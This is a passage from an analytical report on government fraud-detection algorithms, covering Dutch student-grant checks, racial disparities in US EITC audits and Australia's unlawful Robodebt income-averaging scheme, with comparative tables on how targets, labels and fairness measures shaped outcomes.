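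| Per 10,000 students | Dutch origin | Non-European origin |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Low score, visited | 90 (1%) | 140 (2%) |
| High score | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| High score, visited | 100 (10%) | 450 (15%) |
| All visits | 190 | 590 |

Students of non-European origin receive 3.1 times as many visits. If investigators had visited them at the same rates as students of Dutch origin with similar scores, they would have received 70 + 300 = 370 visits. The profile alone would then account for a ratio of 1.9, which the investigators' choices multiplied by a further 1.6.

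The second factor could have arisen without investigators deliberately looking for foreign names. The same gap would appear if they treated living with relatives as suspicious and students of non-European origin lived with relatives more often. Advalvas reported that Dijkgraaf told parliament the new figures suggested a more pronounced bias than the ministry had thought.

These figures measure only statistical parity, not how many honest students in each group DUO investigated. DUO could have studied this with random checks, but the data protection authority found that DUO had never evaluated how the algorithm worked. In November 2024 the authority also found that DUO had given some students higher scores without proper justification (PONT Data&Privacy, *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach*, 2024) and that this breached the GDPR (DataGuidance, *Netherlands*).

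DUO also could not legally justify the indirect discrimination. Because it had never evaluated how well distance from the parents' home worked as a criterion, it could not show that the criterion was appropriate and necessary. That same month the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, about €6,000 each.

A good evaluation might have justified one of the criteria, but people disagree about whether that would be enough. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) called for strict regulation of risk profiling. In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism, which the government set up after the childcare scandal, advised public bodies to stop data-driven profiling in their services altogether. It warned that sorting people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce a forbidden distinction, and named DUO as an example, according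 to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026).

### What each kind of body could establish

| Body | Main evidence | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court, on SyRI | The law and the parties' arguments | The law breached the right to private life | Whether SyRI had discriminated |
| Regulator, on childcare benefits | Scorecards, emails, interviews and site visits | Several uses of nationality were unlawful and discriminatory | How much harm the model had caused |
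| Parliamentary committees | Testimony and government records | Ministers, parliament and judges shared responsibility | What the state owed each family |
| Statistical auditors, on student grants | National data on origin | DUO's process and its profile were both biased | Whether each criterion could be justified |

Unlike the others, the court could deprive a law of its effect. It could also hold the state's secrecy against it, since the state had to show that its safeguards were adequate. But the judges had little evidence about what SyRI did to people. They could not check the system themselves, though they could decide that nobody else was able to either.

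The regulator needed its powers to demand documents and visit offices. In 2017 the tax authority told it that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks on childcare benefit, a statement the director of Toeslagen corrected two years later. The records were still incomplete, because an official had deleted most results of the monthly nationality searches and nobody had documented how the model was trained before March 2016. The regulator also limited its inquiry to childcare benefit. When it learned of another nationality search in June 2020, it left that search out so that it could publish without delay.

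A parliamentary inquiry can criticise a lawful rule. That was essential here because judges had accepted the rule that did most of the damage. An inquiry can also examine politicians' motives and what they knew. Its weaknesses are that parliament judges its own work and that the recommendations are not binding. Parents still needed a compensation scheme, and the children in the 2026 case had to go to court.

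The auditors' comparison could reveal a pattern that DUO had not recorded and that no judge could have seen in a single case. It required no confession or individual student's file, but it did depend on the statistics office having data on origin. DWP, for example, mostly lacked such data for the people its model flagged. The auditors also could not determine from the counts how large a disparity would be acceptable if the criteria did turn out to find fraud.

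## United States tax audits: a different target changes who is selected

The auditors of the Dutch student grants could measure how unevenly DUO had distributed its checks, but not whom a different profile would have selected. Researchers with access to American tax records could test how a different target changes selection, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, audits some returns at random. They ranked the same returns by different targets and compared which taxpayers ranked highest.

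### A benefit paid through the tax return

The earned income tax credit (EITC) tops up the wages of people with low and middle incomes. If the credit is larger than the tax someone owes, the IRS pays them the difference. About 31 million households receive it, at a cost of $64 billion a year, which makes it the country's largest cash-based safety-net programme.

In 2014, the maximum Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) ranged from $496 for a claimant without children to $6,143 for one with three or more, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). A child counts only if they are related to the claimant in one of several specified ways and live with them for more than half the year. Errors are common, and estimates suggest that the IRS pays around 25% of EITC money wrongly.

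In 2014 an automated programme called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited. It combines fixed rules with risk scores, and no examiner reviews its selections. The IRS carried out 94% of its EITC audits by letter. About two-thirds began before the IRS had paid the refund, so the claimant had to wait for the money. If a claimant does not reply in time, the IRS generally refuses the credit.

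### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

Elzayn and colleagues, who included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, used about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. They also had nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen returns from 2010 to 2014, which let them avoid the selective labels problem. They released a first version of the study in January 2023 and published it in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

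The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated audit rates in two ways:

- **Weighting:** A taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. By this method, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a ratio of 2.9.
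- **Fitting a line:** The researchers fitted a straight line relating audits to the estimated probability, and read off the audit rates at 0% and 100%. By this method, the rates were 1.71% and 0.36%, a ratio of 4.7.

Weighting understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The fitted line overstates the gap if the IRS audits people with a higher estimated probability more often than others of the same race. The researchers found both patterns in North Carolina, where they matched 2.5 million returns to voter records that state race. They therefore concluded that the true ratio lay between 2.9 and 4.7.

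Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than others, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often than other taxpayers, which explains part of the racial gap in audit rates. Among EITC claimants alone, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits. The researchers' preferred calculation attributes 70% to 73% of the overall gap to unequal audit rates among claimants, although other reasonable methods give between 32% and 83%.

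Black claimants underpaid by larger amounts on average, but the researchers found that the IRS still audited them more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

### Two targets for the same four returns

A person who claims the EITC can underpay by claiming too much credit or by reporting too little taxable income, and the total underpayment is the sum of the two. The Dependent Database looks for people who do not qualify for refundable credits, much as France's family benefits fund chose to look for overpayments but not underpayments. Four invented returns show the difference this makes.

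| Return | Credit claimed in error | Other tax unpaid | Total underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the children lived mostly with their grandmother | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| B: the claimant's nephew moved out in May | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| C: a builder left out most of his income | $1,500 | $13,500 | $15,000 |
| D: a shop owner exaggerated her expenses | $2,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |

Suppose the IRS can audit two of the four returns. If it ranks them by wrongly claimed credit, it audits A and B and finds $8,000. If it ranks them by total underpayment, it audits C and D and finds $23,000. Both rankings are perfectly accurate, and every selected person owes money. If returns like A and B come more often from one racial group and returns like C and D from another, the choice of target also determines which group the IRS audits more.

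### The simulations

Elzayn and colleagues tested this on real returns:

1. They took the random audits of EITC claimants, for which they knew how much each person had underpaid and why.
2. They ranked the returns by the true amount of a target, as if the IRS knew it in advance. This gives the best result that any model could achieve for that target.
3. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the same amount from information the IRS has before an audit. The model never scored a return on which it had been trained.
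4. They selected the top 1.45% of each ranking, which matches the share of EITC returns that the IRS really audited.
5. They calculated the audit rate for each racial group and the money that the audits would find in a year.

The table uses the weighting method, by which the IRS's real audit rates were 2.99% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others.

| Ranking | Black claimants | Non-Black claimants | Money found per year |
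|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion |
| True credit errors | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion |

With the same kind of model and the same training returns, changing the target from credit errors to total underpayment reversed the racial gap and raised the amount of money found by almost 80%. The share of selected returns that contained some underpayment was almost the same, at 89% for the credit-error model and 90% for the total-underpayment model. An agency that monitored only this share would hardly have noticed the difference between the models.

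The reversal occurs because the two targets select different kinds of mistake. About 80% of the returns with the largest credit errors claimed a child who did not qualify, while 86% of the returns with the largest total underpayments understated business income. By the weighting method, 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had wrongly claimed a child. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates contribute to this difference, because someone who lives with an unmarried partner cannot claim the partner's child even if they help to support the child. The claimants who understated business income by the largest amounts were disproportionately non-Black.

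The total-underpayment model also selects the groups unequally, choosing non-Black claimants 3.8 times as often as Black claimants. The IRS could combine the two targets by randomly splitting all EITC returns into two pools, with 42% ranked by predicted credit errors and 58% by predicted total underpayment. The figures in the table imply that the audit rate would then be about 1.45% for both groups, and that the audits would find about $3.3 billion. The IRS could reach equal rates this way without using anyone's race to select returns, though equal rates are not necessarily the fairest result.

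### How much of the gap comes from the target

The researchers could not publish details of the IRS's confidential selection methods, and their credit model only approximates them. The model produces an audit-rate gap of 1.75 percentage points between Black and non-Black claimants, close to the 1.95-point gap in the real audits.

Even if the IRS knew exactly which returns had credit errors, targeting those errors would still produce a gap of 1.08 points, because the groups make them at different rates. The rest of the model's gap comes from faulty prediction. One likely source is the birth records that the IRS uses to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father's details were missing for 54% of returns on which Black taxpayers claimed children, compared with 37% of other returns claiming children. Black fathers' claims are therefore harder to verify, even when they are correct.

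Better data or different features could reduce the second part. When the researchers removed six important features that were strongly associated with race, the gap shrank substantially and the model performed about as well. The IRS would still have to decide whether to give priority to credit errors. An official might defend that priority on the grounds that wrong payments are easier to stop than to recover. A claimant might reply that a dollar of hidden business income costs the public as much as a dollar of credit paid in error.

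The IRS has some freedom to choose which errors its audits prioritize. Its high EITC audit rate goes back to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted stricter enforcement to protect the credit's funding. Federal law requires the IRS to measure wrong payments, but Congress does not require it to prioritize credit errors over other unpaid tax.

### Predicting the chance of an error or its size

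A model can also predict whether a return contains any error, regardless of the amount. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $1,000 error and another has a 40% chance of a $20,000 error. This model would rank the first return higher. A model that predicts the expected amount of error would rank the second higher, because its expected error is $8,000, compared with $900 for the first.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) examined how the choice of target affects taxpayers at different incomes. The study used the same random audits, but for all taxpayers, and simulated about 1.1 million audits a year. Its yes-or-no target counted only errors above $200.

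| Model | Money found per year | Audits that found no error above $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple yes-or-no model, similar to the IRS's traditional method | $6.1 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest, yes or no | $3.1 billion | 3.5% |
| Random forest, expected amount | $10.2 billion | 23.3% |

The yes-or-no random forest was the most accurate at its task, but it selected nobody from the highest-earning fifth of taxpayers. It concentrated on low- and middle-income taxpayers, whose errors are easier to predict. Predicting amounts instead more than tripled the money found. It also shifted audits toward higher earners, so that audit rates rose with income across almost the whole range.

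At 1.1 million audits, the model that predicts amounts would investigate about 260,000 people a year who had done nothing seriously wrong, compared with about 39,000 for the yes-or-no random forest. These people would generally have higher incomes and be less likely to need a refund to pay the rent, but somebody still has to decide whether the extra revenue justifies auditing them.

Black and colleagues also tested a model that kept the yes-or-no target and added a fairness constraint, which is closer to what Amsterdam did. When they required an equal chance of catching errors at every income level, the money found fell to $0.7 billion and the model still selected too few of the highest earners. In this case, changing the target worked far better than adding a fairness constraint.

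The effect on the racial gap was less consistent. When Elzayn and colleagues trained models on EITC claimants to predict whether an error passed a $100 cut-off, rather than its size, audits shifted towards Black claimants if the models covered all unpaid tax, but away from them if they covered only credit errors. The kind of error affected the racial gap more than the choice between predicting likelihood and predicting size.

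### The cost of harder audits

Checking a business takes much more work than asking for proof that a child lives with a claimant. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that an EITC audit costs the IRS about $370 in staff time if the return has substantial business income, and $23 if it does not. Of the returns chosen for predicted credit errors, 3% had such income, compared with 93% of those chosen for predicted total underpayment. Changing the target from credit errors to total underpayment would therefore raise the annual cost from $13 million to $134 million.

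They reply that spending the extra $121 million would uncover an extra $1.8 billion, or about $15 per dollar. With a much more cautious estimate of audit costs, it would still uncover about $6 per dollar. Subtracting the cost of each audit before ranking the tax returns hardly changed the racial pattern.

This is a good argument for a larger budget, but it does not help an agency that cannot get one. With only the original $13 million, the IRS could afford about a tenth as many of the harder audits. At the average amount found, they would yield around $400 million, far less than the $2.3 billion from credit audits. The highest-ranked returns would bring in more than the average, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

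Black and colleagues also studied the whole tax system. When they selected the audits with the best return per dollar within a fixed budget of $125 million, the audits fell almost entirely on people with lower incomes. An audit in the highest income group could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

However, low-income audits are cheap partly because the IRS conducts them by letter and treats silence as an admission that the claim was wrong. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of EITC audits by letter ended against the claimant because the person did not respond, the letter could not be delivered or the evidence was insufficient. Some of those people may have been entitled to the credit. Elzayn and colleagues note that failing to respond is more common among Black taxpayers. If the IRS measures success by money per hour of staff time, it will favour audits of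 people who are unlikely to answer. The IRS could narrow the cost difference by checking more business deductions by letter, which it said it planned to study.

### The IRS's response and the loss of staff

On 15 May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, answered questions from Ron Wyden, chair of the Senate Finance Committee, about the study. He stressed that the IRS does not consider race when it selects returns, according to the text in Tax Notes' *Werfel, Wyden Discuss Fixing Racial Disparities in Audit Rates* (2023). But he accepted that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. He promised changes before the next tax filing season.

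One option was the change that the researchers had simulated. L.A. Focus' *Report finds Blacks audited three to five times more than non-Black taxpayers* quotes the letter as mentioning "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims". Werfel later told Wyden that the IRS had begun changing its selection algorithms and would audit fewer low-income taxpayers and more high earners, partnerships and large corporations, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Readout of Briefing with IRS Commissioner Werfel*.

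The IRS could audit fewer low-income people without changing the target it uses to select them. If it halved its EITC audits but selected them as before, the 2014 figures imply that the overall audit rate for Black taxpayers would fall from 2.9 times the rate for non-Black taxpayers to about 2.2 times. The ratio among EITC claimants would remain 2.9.

The IRS has since lost much of its capacity for complex audits. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026) reports that the agency lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025 (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). The share of refundable credits that the IRS paid wrongly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). The shortage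 of examiners makes cheap audits by letter more attractive, and the rise in wrong payments strengthens the case for using them to check credit claims.

*IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) reported that audits still fell mainly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, while middle earners were the least likely to be audited. Audit rates by income cannot show whether the racial gap among EITC claimants has narrowed. To find out, researchers would have to estimate race from names and neighbourhoods again, using newer returns.

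## Australia's Robodebt: a rule that contradicted the law

American law leaves the IRS some choice about which errors its audits prioritise. Australian law gave the benefits agency no such choice about how to measure a recipient's income, but from July 2015 to November 2019 the agency used a different measure anyway. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, had no risk score and learned nothing from past cases. It applied a fixed rule, and the result was a demand for money, not an investigation. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. (All sums are in Australian dollars.)

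### From a yearly total to a debt

Many Australian benefits shrink as the recipient earns more. Since July 2010, the law has applied this income test to each fortnight separately, and recipients have had to report their earnings every fortnight, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The overview of its findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that the test is fortnightly because a person who earns little or nothing in a given fortnight needs help then.

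The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had compared recipients' reports with tax records for years. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and, where necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt began with a plan for 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, or about 14 times as many per year, with as little staff involvement as possible. It worked as follows:

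1. DHS obtained the yearly income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office and compared it with what the person had declared.
2. If the figures differed, DHS wrote to the person and told them to confirm or correct the employer's figure.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the figure, the system divided it equally among the fortnights of the period the employer had given. That period was often the whole financial year. This step is called income averaging.
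4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the system treated the difference as an overpayment.
5. DHS demanded the total, could add a 10% penalty, and could take the money from later benefits or a tax refund.

Agreeing with the employer's figure was risky even when the figure was correct. The letter did not warn people that DHS would spread the income over fortnights in which they had not worked.

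### A false debt from correct reports

To illustrate the error with invented figures, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $100 without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, and correctly reports each time that she earned nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year.

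| Each fortnight on benefit | Under the law | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty. Averaging also makes her income look $1,000 too low in each fortnight she worked, but this doesn't reduce the debt, because she claimed nothing then.

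Suppose a man earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for the same 13 fortnights and falsely reported no income. The records would again show $26,000 for the year and 13 reports of zero. He would get the same demand for $5,850, but he would actually owe it. Because the two people's records are identical, telling them apart requires other evidence, such as their payslips.

The woman's situation was more typical. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, analysed government data for the Royal Commission and found that almost no recipients had stable earnings throughout the year, according to ANU Reporter. Whiteford wrote in The Conversation that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

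### Unlawful on any measure of fairness

The woman's debt was wrong because the law made her benefit depend on her income in each fortnight, and the rule used a different number. Seeing this does not require comparing groups or choosing between false positive rates and predictive parity. Equal error rates for men and women would not have made the debts lawful.

In 2021 the Federal Court declared Robodebt debts invalid where the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the Department of Human Services had relied only on averaged tax data to assume that the person earned more than they reported. The department could have used an average if it had other evidence that the person's income was probably constant.

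Robodebt was therefore a plain misspecification, unlike the harsh recovery rule in the Dutch childcare scandal, which judges had upheld for years.

### The advice that officials ignored

Lawyers identified the misspecification before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, ministers were told in a briefing that DSS considered new legislation necessary. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and consider the changes to the law.

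Within two weeks, a draft of the Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme. The Royal Commission did not accept that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging had been dropped. It also found that Morrison, by not asking why the legal position had reversed, had allowed Cabinet to be misled.

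By early 2017 newspapers were running many stories about false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, investigated the scheme. DSS gave him a new legal opinion that officials could use averaging "as a last resort" when a recipient supplied no information. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. His April 2017 report concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information, and ministers cited it against critics from then on.

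People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 decisions by the end of May 2017. DHS corrected those individual cases but neither appealed to the tribunal's higher level nor changed the system. Few people outside the department could see the pattern, because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) uses Robodebt to show the limits of individual appeals, which overturned some people's debts but did not stop the system from making demands on the many who did not appeal.

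### From one woman's tax refund to a class action

Deanna Amato, a local government employee, learned of her alleged debt in January 2019, when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. According to Carney (2019), DHS had sent its letters to an old address and claimed that she owed $2,754 for student support in 2012. After she went to court, DHS recalculated the debt as $1.48.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaged income could not establish a debt without evidence of steady earnings. The government then conceded Amato's case. On 27 November the Federal Court made orders, agreed by both sides, that her debt was invalid. The court explained that there was "no probative material" to show that the average matched her real income, according to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The Canberra Times reported that the government also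 conceded that the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful.

Eight days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and recipients had started a class action the same day. In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. It settled the class action that November, on the first day of the trial. In June 2021 the court approved a further payment of $112 million, including legal costs.

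Justice Murphy, who approved that settlement, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two class members asked to appeal against the settlement so that they could claim misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm.

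The parties agreed on a larger settlement in 2025, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million:

- **Compensation:** Up to $475 million goes to the compensation fund. People from whom the government took money can generally choose a fixed $1,750. Others who had an unlawful debt can get $1,000 if they show that it caused them a loss. Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring more.
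- **Costs:** Up to $13.5 million covers legal costs and up to $60 million covers administration.

The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if an unlawful debt materially contributed to that death.

About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS. Services Australia, which replaced DHS, says the law firm running the scheme expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028. Parliament passed a law in September 2026 that exempts the payments from tax and benefit income tests. The company that helped fund the appeal received $35 million from the compensation fund under the court's orders and has challenged its share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

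No trial has tested what the officials knew, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either person for prosecution, because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

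### The aim of saving money

The rule was plainly misspecified under the law, but it suited its promoters' savings target, which helps to explain why legal advice alone did not stop it. Robodebt accounted for most of the $1.7 billion that the government expected to save over five years from a budget package. The Cabinet proposal put the gross savings from the first 866,857 reviews at $1.1 billion, or nearly $1,270 per review. Asking employers for payslips would have taken staff time and removed many of the debts.

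Recovering real overpayments to save public money is a legitimate aim, but how hard to pursue it was politically contested. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission contrasted offering support willingly with treating welfare recipients as a cost to reduce by any available means, and said Robodebt exemplified the second attitude. Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022), a Senate committee report, called for a Royal Commission, but the government senators dissented. Michelle Rowland, the attorney-general in the Labor government that agreed to the larger settlement, called the scheme "illegal and immoral" (Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*), though the statute establishes only that it was illegal.

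The scheme failed even as a way of saving money. The government had to return what it had collected, and the two settlements will cost it up to $660.5 million more. The New Daily (2025) puts the total liability at almost $2.43 billion, but that figure includes revenue the government had budgeted for and then gave up. The government had no right to that revenue because the debts were unlawful, so losing it is not a cost in the same sense as paying compensation.

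### Who should bear the risk of error

Officials and recipients also disagreed about who should lose out when nobody had good records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove debts from as long as five years earlier, although the DHS website had told them to keep payslips for only six months and some of their employers had closed. Community Legal Centres Australia points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that DHS had legal power to demand the records itself.

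Averaging was the normal outcome, although it was defended as a last resort. By 27 January 2017, it had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The defence has some force, because a person who owes money could otherwise avoid repaying it by ignoring the letters. But in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and DHS was writing to former recipients at addresses that could be years old.

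Parliament could have changed the law to allow averaging. The Royal Commission noted that the change would have had to apply to benefits people had already received and would certainly have met opposition. If it had passed, the woman in the example might lawfully have owed $5,850. She would then have had to argue that the law was unjust, which supporters of the savings could have disputed. The case against Robodebt was simple because Parliament had already decided, in the existing statute, that entitlement depended on need in each fortnight. Officials avoided reopening that decision in public by leaving averaging out of the Cabinet proposal.

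The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, and include any legal advice on that question. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process.

The law is a less useful guide to the cases of people who did owe something. Some sent in their payslips after receiving a Robodebt letter, and DHS used them to calculate a valid debt. These people get nothing from the 2026 settlement, and one objector told the court that this was unacceptable because they had "done nothing wrong". Justice Beach considered the exclusion fair because the government had never raised an unlawful debt against them. The Royal Commission doubted that many of the real overpayments were large enough to justify disrupting people's lives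 years later, and nobody knows how many cost more to recover than they brought in.

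## What the cases share and where they differ

Courts could decide whether Robodebt complied with a statute, but no statute said which households the other agencies should check first, so those agencies had to choose for themselves. The table compares all ten systems. Its column on groups includes comparisons that journalists, auditors and researchers made afterwards.

| System | Target | Source of labels | Agency's fairness measure | Groups compared | Compared with | Main objectors | Outcome |
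|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Application worth investigating | Staff judgments of past cases | False positive share | Nationality, sex, age, parenthood | Caseworkers | Participation Council | City stopped the pilot in 2023 |
| Rotterdam | Money reclaimed, or benefit ended or adjusted | Past investigations | Overrepresentation among high scores | Sex, language, parenthood | Random selection | City auditors, a union, journalists | City suspended it in 2021 |
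| Sweden | Secret | Secret | Two-step test, added later | Sex, background, income, education | Random selection | The agency's supervisor, journalists | Agency withdrew it in 2025 |
| France | Overpayment of at least €600 over at least six months | Random checks | None chosen | Household type, benefits, income, nationality | Previous model | 25 organisations, rights ombudsperson | New model in use; court challenge |
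| UK advances | Fraudulent request | Outcomes of past requests | Statistical and predictive parity | Age, nationality, couples, illness | Random selection | Public Law Project, MPs | DWP kept it |
| SyRI | Possible benefit, tax or labour-law fraud | None disclosed | None disclosed | None | Nothing disclosed | Civil society groups, a union | Court struck down the law in 2020 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Incorrect application | Past applications | None known | Nationality, income, household type | Nothing known | Parents, regulator | Model ended in 2019; fine and compensation |
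| Dutch student grants | Higher grant claimed while living at home | None; officials wrote the criteria | None known | Migration background | Nothing known | Students' lawyers, journalists | Minister stopped it in 2023; refunds |
| US tax credit audits | Wrongly claimed credit | Not public | None known | Race | Simulated alternatives | Researchers, a senator | IRS promised changes in 2023 |
| Robodebt | None; a fixed rule | None | None | None | Nothing | Recipients, tribunal, government lawyers | Unlawful; refunds and settlements |

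Of these agencies, only Amsterdam is known to have chosen a fairness measure before its model affected any applicant. CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and it did not produce its study of the highest scores until a year after its opponents went to court.

The size of a disparity does not explain which systems survived. Amsterdam dropped a model that wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, while DWP kept one that, by the same measure, probably flags people aged 55 to 65 wrongly about three times as often as people aged 35 to 44.

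### Six choices that every system fixes

An agency that selects claims for checking settles the following matters, even if nobody there discusses them. Each led to a dispute in at least one of the cases.

1. What counts as the wrong. Dutch parents contested for years the rule that a small unpaid contribution could cost them their whole childcare benefit. Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme's *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Dutch state commission on discrimination, adds that the government has stretched the term "fraud", which makes it hard to establish what a profile is for.
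2. Which errors matter. CNAF looks for overpayments, while members of its ethics committee objected that families also receive too little.
3. Whose burden is counted. The Swedish agency held that an investigation disadvantages nobody, whereas Lighthouse Reports counted the honest parents whom the model had selected. The journalists also tried a measure called equal burden, under which a group that makes half of the mistakes should make up half of the people flagged. That measure ignores how many of the flags are wrong.
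4. Which groups are compared. Amsterdam corrected its model for nationality. Hans de Zwart warned the city that this would not protect women with a migration background.
5. How much disparity is tolerated. DWP found it reasonable to keep its model, although the National Audit Office reported that it flagged older people and non-UK nationals too often. Rotterdam went to the other extreme and would not accept any link with origin.
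6. What the system is compared with. A data scientist in Amsterdam compared Smart Check with caseworkers who were themselves biased. The Participation Council compared it with not scoring applicants at all.

### Rival explanations

The failures might be due to ordinary technical and administrative faults rather than disputed objectives. If so, fixing the faults should eliminate the disparities and the objections.

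Wrong or inconsistent labels did harm. Amsterdam's labels depended on the judgment of individual staff, and DWP counts an honest claimant who can't find a document as a fraudster. But American researchers found a large racial gap even when they ranked tax returns by the credit errors that random audits had established.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) shows more directly how the choice of label can matter by itself. It re-examines a well-known American commercial algorithm for managing patients' care, using synthetic data based on 48,784 patient-years. The study compares two models of the same kind, one trained to predict a patient's costs and the other the number of illnesses. When the researchers treated both models' outputs as predictions of illness, the cost model erred in the same groups of patients as the commercial algorithm's score. They flagged no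 group for the illness model, whose error in each of the main groups was at most a quarter of an illness per patient. The commercial score was almost exactly right on average, predicting 1.35 illnesses per patient against an actual 1.36, so a check of the overall average would have missed the problem.

The dispute there is fairly easy to settle because few people would defend using cost to measure how ill someone is, whereas both tax targets have reasonable defenders.

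Selective labels explain much of what went wrong in Rotterdam, where almost all of the training cases began with a tip or other signal. They cannot explain the French results, because CNAF has now trained its model on randomly checked files and single parents are still heavily over-represented among the highest scores. Random checks don't settle whether a model is fair either. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on risks that selective records conceal, warns that a valid result for a whole population does not establish fairness between groups, and that collecting more data on particular groups can itself burden them.

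Small samples could explain the inconclusive result of Rotterdam's 2017 pilot and part of the reversal in Amsterdam. Chance cannot plausibly explain the American racial gap, which researchers measured in about 148 million tax returns, or the pattern among more than 300,000 Dutch students.

A change in the population is another plausible explanation in Amsterdam, where the training cases were all past investigations. This explanation can be tested in France, where CNAF replaced a 2018 model with one trained on newer files. Single parents' share of the highest scores hardly changed, so outdated data wasn't the main reason they scored high.

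Proxies such as distance from the parents' home help explain the disparity among Dutch students. Deleting proxies sometimes works, as it did in the American tax study.

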